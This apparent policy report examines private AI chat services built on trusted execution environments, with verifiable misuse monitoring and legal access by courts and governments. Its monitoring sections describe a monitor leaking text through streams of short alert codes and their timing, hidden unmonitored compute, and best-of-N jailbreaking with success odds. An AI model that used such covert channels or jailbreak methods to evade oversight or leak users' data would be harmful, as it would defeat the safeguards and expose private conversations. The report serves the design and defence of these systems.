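A provider could make the monitoring verifiable by running it inside a trusted execution environment. One possible design has three programs on the protected machine. The model answers the prompt, and a monitor examines the conversation for misuse. A third program, the gate, controls all output except the encrypted answer to the user, and lets through only codes from a short fixed list, such as "cyberattack, high severity".

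The monitor also needs a record of earlier conversations. The machine could encrypt this record and get the key from a service that releases it only to approved software. The signed report would cover all three programs, so the user's device could refuse a machine whose operator had replaced the gate with one that let text through.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the reasoning behind this kind of design. It argues that safety rules can apply to how a service handles data, so nobody has to read the data. The software would have to send every prompt through safety classifiers and access checks. Flagged conversations would go to a second private AI system, which would decide what to do about them. An auditor would check the software using the same attestation that the user's phone uses, without seeing any conversations. Gloria Z wrote the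 analysis during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and it doesn't necessarily represent the institute's view.

This could work for other rules too. A service that has to exclude children could accept an outside company's cryptographic proof that the user is an adult, without learning who the user is.

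The design has the same weaknesses as other attested services. For example, a determined operator may be able to break the hardware, and the measurement doesn't cover every setting.

A larger gap is that the auditor may not know about every machine. Attestation can show that one virtual machine has a monitor, but the operator could start another on the same computer without one. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator hid 1% of them, the hidden GPUs would perform 10¹⁷ operations a second. In 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, they would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. That example is about secretly training a model, and giving a favoured customer unmonitored answers would take much less computing power.

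### How much a short code can reveal

The gate limits how much can leave the machine, but a short code can still reveal something important. Suppose the monitor has 21 categories of misuse and three levels of severity, which makes 63 possible alerts. Adding "nothing to report" makes 64 (2⁶) possible messages, so each message carries at most six bits of information.

A six-bit code is far too small to contain a biopsy report, but a malicious monitor could use a series of codes to leak text one character at a time. Six bits give 64 possible codes, enough to represent 26 lowercase letters, 26 capitals, ten digits, a space and a full stop. Twelve alerts could therefore reveal a 12-character password. The total amount leaked depends on how often the gate lets the monitor send a code.

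| What the gate allows | Most that could leave in 30 days |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no signal a day | 30 bits |
| One of 64 codes a day | 180 bits, or 30 characters |
| One of 64 codes after each of 1,000 requests a day | 180,000 bits, or 30,000 characters |

The last row amounts to about 5,000 words, enough for a patient's whole medical history. A provider that promises a limited signal should therefore also limit how often the signal goes out. OpenAI's preview doesn't specify how many categories there are or how often OpenAI can receive an alert.

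The timing of an alert can carry information too. If the monitor can send an alert at any of the 60 minutes in an hour, the timing adds almost six bits, nearly doubling what one alert can reveal. The gate could prevent this by sending a message of the same size at the same time every day, even when there is nothing to report, but a serious alert might then wait almost 24 hours.

Even a one-bit signal from the monitor can violate a person's privacy if it reveals that they have asked about abortion. Limiting the signal's size prevents the provider from copying conversations, but users also need to know what the signal means.

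### Appeals and false alarms

A provider that has only a code will find it hard to tell whether an alert is correct. Suppose a monitor checks a million accounts, ten of which belong to attackers. It catches nine attackers but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other accounts. It would produce about 1,009 alerts, and fewer than 1% would be correct.

A reviewer who could read the conversations might clear most of these accounts quickly. Anthropic acknowledges that a person still helps by confirming real misuse and dismissing false alarms. Without the text, the provider has to rely on the customer's explanation or restrict many innocent accounts. If it acted only on the most severe alerts, it would probably miss some attackers.

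Tetali, who leads a team at OpenAI that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access. The talk lists appeals among the problems such systems still have to solve, and also mentions security incidents and software updates. Updates are awkward because a provider may want to change its monitor within hours of discovering a new kind of attack, while outside reviewers need time to examine the new version before users' devices accept it.

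### When the customer is the attacker

Anthropic's system suits a hospital whose account a criminal has stolen, or whose AI agent has started breaking into other computers. The hospital is the victim and has a strong reason to act on the alert, called a Safety Case. If criminals set up a company to get access to Claude, however, the Safety Case would go to them. They would learn that Anthropic's software had detected a pattern, and they could change their methods.

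Checking customers beforehand reduces this risk. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page asks organisations to complete a form so the company can confirm their eligibility, but doesn't guarantee access. This check may exclude many new front companies, but it can't exclude a dishonest employee at a respectable bank who also has access to the alerts.

OpenAI's design handles a dishonest customer better, because OpenAI receives its own signal and can suspend the account. The customer could still appeal with invented conversations, but the provider could guard against that by keeping a hash of each original conversation. The hashes would also show whether the customer had deleted or changed stored records before the monitor reached them.

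Misuse is also harder to detect when attackers spread it across the accounts of several customer companies. If each company's conversations are stored separately, a monitor that examines one company at a time might find only a harmless-looking part of the attack. The provider could compare alerts from different companies, but this would not help if no part of the attack triggered an alert on its own.

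### Secret classifiers and lawful speech

Verifiable privacy depends on software that outsiders can inspect, but misuse classifiers depend partly on secrecy. If a provider publishes its classifier, attackers can run it on their own computers and reword their requests until none triggers an alert. But if the provider keeps the classifier secret, users can't tell what it flags.

Gloria Z leaves open whether a provider can keep parts of its system secret without making an audit useless. A model's secret weights are only inputs to arithmetic, so an auditor may not need them. But AI systems are complicated, and an auditor who sees only part of one might misjudge what the software does.

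The gate is a partial answer. It can be a small public program, so reviewers can confirm that it releases at most six bits even if they don't know how the classifier works. But they can't confirm that code 17 means malware. The provider could retrain the classifier, perhaps under pressure from a government, so that code 17 also identifies people planning a lawful protest, and the gate would still send the same code. If the signed report covers the classifier, outsiders would know that it had changed, but not why.

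Privacy advocates have good reason to worry that safety monitoring will lead to mass surveillance. Moxie Marlinspike said in November 2026 that AI safety is building "a machinery of mass surveillance". Gloria Z calls mass surveillance, excused as a "freedom tax" for safety, one of the most worrying directions AI could take. But the analysis concludes that attested services could allow safety monitoring without mass surveillance. Auditors could use the same method to check that a government isn't using AI to spy on people.

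That would require outsiders to test the classifier as well as the gate. A provider could let independent reviewers examine the classifier under a confidentiality agreement and publish the total number of alerts in each category. It could also build the gate to send every alert to both the customer and the provider. If the software flagged a hospital because its nurses were discussing a strike, the hospital would find out and could complain. OpenAI plans to send its business customers full alerts, which should make this kind of abuse harder to hide.

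### What consumer services do instead

Neither system protects the patient with a personal account. OpenAI's covers eligible business and API customers, and Anthropic's retention rule didn't affect personal Claude accounts because the company already kept conversations from them. Providers of ordinary chatbots can look for patterns in stored conversations.

Private consumer services have less information for detecting misuse. Meta's Incognito Chat runs on servers that delete messages after answering, so they cannot compare a new conversation with earlier ones. A service like this mainly has to stop misuse during the conversation. Its developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and run a classifier on the same protected machine. Both can use everything in the current conversation, but they lose that context if an attacker starts a new one.

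In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends many variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If each variation arrives in a new conversation, the service can't recognise the last one as the 300th attempt.

The service can limit the number of attempts without reading them. It could give each account 20 anonymous single-use credentials a day, like those Apple uses to hide who sent a request. The attacker's chance of success would fall to about 18% a day, and sending all 300 variations would take 15 days. An attacker with many accounts could go faster, and a patient with a lot of questions might run out of credentials.

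The danger also depends on the model. Criminals can download the open-weight models behind Confer and Brave's Leo and run them without monitoring, so offering those models privately gives criminals little they couldn't already get. This argument doesn't apply to the strongest closed models, which attackers can normally reach only through a provider. Anthropic limits its retention rule to those models.

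OpenAI has said that it wants to offer private AI to everyone, which would bring this problem to consumers. A hospital has a security team that can investigate an alert, but a patient with a personal account does not. If the user is a criminal working alone, sending them the alert would only warn them that their misuse had been detected.

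## What can courts and governments obtain from a service that cannot read its users' data?

Courts and police usually get chatbot conversations by ordering the provider to hand over its records. If the provider never had a conversation in readable form and erased it after answering, it has no conversation to hand over, as Christakis and Swire point out in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*. But the provider usually has other records about the user, and a government might order it to change how the service works.

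### What an ordinary order reaches

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs police demands for messages a company holds. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act requires a warrant for prompts and answers, since courts have long treated what people type into websites as electronic communications. Federal agents seem to agree, since they have served warrants on OpenAI and on xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The law firm Perkins Coie says it is still an open question whether the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, also protects these conversations.

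The agents who went to OpenAI already knew a prompt and wanted the account behind it. With a broader version of this "reverse" warrant, investigators could seek the accounts of everyone who had asked a chatbot about a particular drug. A service that keeps no conversations can't run that search. Google once faced similar warrants to identify people whose phones had been near a crime scene, and these grew to over a quarter of all its American warrants. Pfefferkorn notes that Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

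Police can also ask a provider to preserve records while they seek a warrant. Christakis warns that the provider then keeps those records without the user's knowledge, even if the user later deletes them. But a preservation request can't recover a question the server has already erased.

Encryption leaves much other information exposed. The provider may know the patient's name, phone number and payment details, and when they used the service. In 2021 Proton, the company behind Lumo, obeyed a Swiss order to record the IP address of a French climate activist's email account, although it couldn't read the encrypted messages. Governments can also demand new kinds of metadata. Knodel and colleagues describe Indian rules from 2021 that require messaging platforms to identify who first shared a message, which doesn't involve revealing its contents to the platform.

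A relay makes it harder to link a request to a user, but a court with power over both the provider and the relay company could order them to record when requests arrive and try to match the times. Police may also find the conversation on the patient's phone. If a private service sends flagged chats to human reviewers, Barczentewicz points out that those copies can again be subpoenaed.

Orders in the European Union work similarly. Since August 2026, an EU regulation has allowed authorities in one member country to order a provider in another to produce electronic evidence, normally within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers encrypted data but doesn't oblige providers to decrypt it. It applies to data-processing services only if storage is a defining part of the service, so it may apply more clearly to a chatbot that saves conversations than to one that doesn't.

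### Data held in another country

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. If a German hospital used an American provider's data centre in Frankfurt, the location would therefore do little to keep its prompts from American police. Congress passed the law during a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland, after an appeals court had ruled that an American warrant didn't cover them.

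This still worries European buyers. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry that he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval.

EU law, by contrast, restricts disclosure to foreign governments. Under the GDPR, EU countries generally recognise a foreign court's order to transfer personal data only if it is based on an international agreement. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to protect non-personal data from foreign government access that would conflict with EU law. A provider facing conflicting US and EU obligations may find it useful to be unable to comply with an order, and the CLOUD Act doesn't require it to be able to decrypt data.

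The protection that encryption in use provides depends on who can access the plaintext. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, could not envisage a technical measure that would protect data from excessive foreign surveillance when a cloud provider needs the plaintext to do its work. But it accepted, under strict conditions, splitting data between companies in different countries so that no single company could reconstruct it, much as multiparty computation does.

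Homomorphic encryption with a key in Germany should avoid the problem, since the provider never has the plaintext. A trusted execution environment is harder to classify because the American company's machine decrypts the hospital's prompts, though its staff can't ordinarily read them. A court could in theory order the company to attack its own server with an interposer. That order would be far more unusual than a demand for a file, and the hospital's protection would depend partly on judges refusing to issue it.

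### Ordering a company to alter its software

A government that wanted to read what the patient asks Meta's Incognito Chat next month could order Meta to change the server software to save a copy. Phones would reject the new version until Meta added it to the transparency log, so the change would leave a public record even if the law forbade Meta to mention the order.

That trace might come too late. If a company took the full 90 days that Apple allows itself to publish a release, an investigation that needed one week of conversations could finish before anyone examined the release.

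It's also hard to identify which anonymous request is the patient's, so the altered software might have to copy everyone's conversations or search them all for a name. A judge who would readily approve surveillance of one suspect might well refuse to approve surveillance of every user.

The government could aim at other companies or other parts of the system instead:

| Order | What the government could get | What might expose it |
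|---|---|---|
| Provider alters the server software | Later prompts, possibly from every user | The log entry, if someone examines the release |
| Provider sends one user an altered app | That user's later prompts | Someone comparing the app with the public version |
| Cloud operator tampers with a server | Later prompts on that server | Possibly nothing |
| Chip maker hands over a signing key | Later prompts diverted to a false server | A check against a list of approved machines |
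| Provider withdraws the protected service | Later prompts that users send through an ordinary one | Users notice that the feature has gone |

An order to the chip maker is a particular problem for these services because it requires no new entry in the software log. The order would put the government in the same position as a thief with a stolen signing key. The government would still have to divert the patient's connection and, on Apple's Google Cloud servers, get a second manufacturer's help.

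It is uncertain whether an American court could make AMD, for example, hand over its key. The government might rely on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help with surveillance, partly because the company wasn't too far removed from the investigation. AMD could argue that it is too far removed, since it never handles the patient's messages.

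The case of Lavabit, an email service, is a partial precedent for demanding encryption keys. In 2013 the FBI sought Lavabit's private key to monitor one customer, though the key would have exposed every customer's traffic. A court fined Lavabit $5,000 a day until it gave up the key, and its founder then shut the service down. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, but only because Lavabit had raised its main arguments too late.

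### The disputes over phones and messages

The best-known American attempt to compel a company to write new software did not settle whether courts can do so. In 2016 a court ordered Apple to write a version of the iPhone's operating system that would let the FBI guess the passcode of a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The FBI needed Apple because an iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone. By then a judge in Brooklyn had rejected a similar request, so each side had a ruling in its favour.

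Britain has a more explicit power, the technical capability notice, which the government can issue under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Liberty (2026), a civil-liberties group, describes it as a secret order to change a service so that Britain can use its surveillance powers. A company that receives a notice can't confirm that it has, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record.

One such notice concerned Apple's Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the keys to iCloud data on users' own devices. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* cites a court filing that said the notice covered iCloud users anywhere in the world. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature in Britain instead of building a back door.

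The dispute has been hard to follow because both sides had to argue it largely in secret. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had dropped its demand for access to Americans' data. Weeks later the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The tribunal that hears such cases dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026. Two members of Congress said Britain allowed Apple to brief the US attorney general and vice president on the dispute, but not Congress.

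On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin, 2026). It hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, according to the judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

Apple's side can cite a 2024 decision by the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind Britain. In Podchasov v. Russia, the court decided that Russia could not justify making the messaging service Telegram decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages, because doing so would weaken encryption for everyone. A government could answer that a chatbot is different because the company runs one end of the conversation. Whether a protected server counts as an "end" could therefore matter in court as well as in advertising.

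### What the GDPR makes of it

Privacy law probably still applies to services such as Meta's, even if the provider can't read a user's biopsy report. The GDPR counts almost any operation on personal data as processing, including automated ones, so a protected server processes the report even if no employee sees it. In 2018 the EU's top court also held that companies can share responsibility for personal data they can't access. The case concerned the operator of a Facebook page who received only anonymous statistics about visitors.

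In September 2025 the same court ruled that data with identifying details replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't reasonably work out whom it concerns. A homomorphic service that receives only ciphertext from an anonymous user might rely on that ruling. Meta would have a harder time doing so, because it owns the server where the question is decrypted and chooses the software that decrypts it. If the patient types their name into the chat, that software receives the name too.

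The GDPR requires security that suits the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. It mentions encryption as an example but doesn't specify encryption of data in use. Its rules on data protection by design require companies to build in safeguards from the start and, by default, to use only the data they need. Trusted hardware with immediate deletion fits both requirements well. Barczentewicz hopes regulators will treat Incognito Chat as a benchmark. As such protection becomes common and cheap, a hospital's supplier may find it harder to call it unreasonable.

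A company that suffers a data breach also doesn't have to notify the people affected if encryption made the stolen data unintelligible to the thief. This exemption would apply if someone copied a server's encrypted memory, but probably not if they used DDRop to read the plaintext.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has gone further than most regulators by saying, in its 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies, that trusted execution environments can help companies meet their duties on security and data protection by design. It also warns about side channels, and it doesn't certify any particular AI service. No European regulator appears to have decided publicly whether a chatbot on protected hardware satisfies the GDPR, so a hospital would still have to make and document its own assessment.

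### Rules that ask for encryption in use

The clearest legal pressure to protect data during processing comes from financial regulation. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Its technical standards require firms to set rules for encrypting data in use where necessary. If they can't encrypt it, they must process it in a separated and protected environment or take equivalent measures. A bank could therefore cite confidential computing as one way to comply, although "where necessary" leaves it plenty of discretion.

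In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and several partner agencies published voluntary guidance on securing AI data that recommended secure enclaves, another name for trusted execution environments. In October 2025 the European Commission published a framework for public buyers to score cloud suppliers' independence from foreign control, and used it in a tender worth up to €180 million. The framework favours bidders that let customers control their encryption keys, but a bidder could do this for stored files and still process prompts unencrypted.

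None of these rules gives an individual the right to a chatbot that its provider can't read.

### The evidence that disappears

The same technology can hurt people who need a record of what a chatbot said. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They had found his long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, and those conversations are central to their case. An Incognito Chat disappears by default when the user leaves it, so a family in their position might find no record on the phone or at the company.

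They would also have trouble showing what the provider knew. Christakis and Swire call this consequence "no knowledge, no liability". Much of the recent litigation against chatbot companies depends on what they knew or should have known, so a company that monitors conversations carefully can create evidence against itself, while one that can't read them avoids this. A family couldn't recover what the software had told their child, but they could still argue that the company should have designed better safeguards, and experts could test the approved version of the software if someone had kept it.

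Providers sometimes warn the police on their own initiative, and a provider without access to conversations will have less to report. OpenAI was criticized for not warning the police before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. If the conversations had taken place in Meta's Incognito Chat, nobody at Meta could have read them and decided whether to report them.

More than half of criminal investigations include a request for electronic evidence from another country, according to Europol's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges*. TechRadar's *Europol doesn't only want an encryption backdoor, but also your metadata* quotes Europol as saying that end-to-end encryption makes warrants for content "unserviceable". The British government argues that a judge can already authorise a search of someone's home, parcel or car, and that "the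 online world is no different".

Defenders of encryption reply that police have never had so much other evidence. Christakis and Swire list location records, device metadata, facial recognition and cloud backups, and argue that police still have many other sources if they lose access to one kind of conversation. This is persuasive for a burglary that the suspect merely discussed with a chatbot, but much less so when the chatbot's own words may have contributed to the harm, because a location record can't show what the chatbot said.

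Legislators may require such services to provide access. The European Commission (2025) promised a "Technology Roadmap on encryption" for 2026 to identify ways for police to read encrypted data lawfully while safeguarding security and rights. EFF and more than 80 other signatories urged it to change course, and EFF says no method of lawful access to end-to-end encrypted messages can preserve their security. In July 2026, however, the European Parliament agreed to keep letting platforms scan messages voluntarily for child sexual abuse material but wanted encrypted communications excluded, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*.

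Companies may also drop encryption before any law forces them to. Less than a week before announcing Incognito Chat, Meta ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram messages. It said few people had used the feature, though some outside analysts suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups.

A law that required companies to keep chatbot conversations for six months would rule out any service that erases them after answering, even if the law never mentioned encryption. Such a law would face a serious obstacle in the EU, because in 2014 the EU's top court struck down a law that made phone and internet companies store metadata about nearly everyone, even though that law didn't cover what people said.
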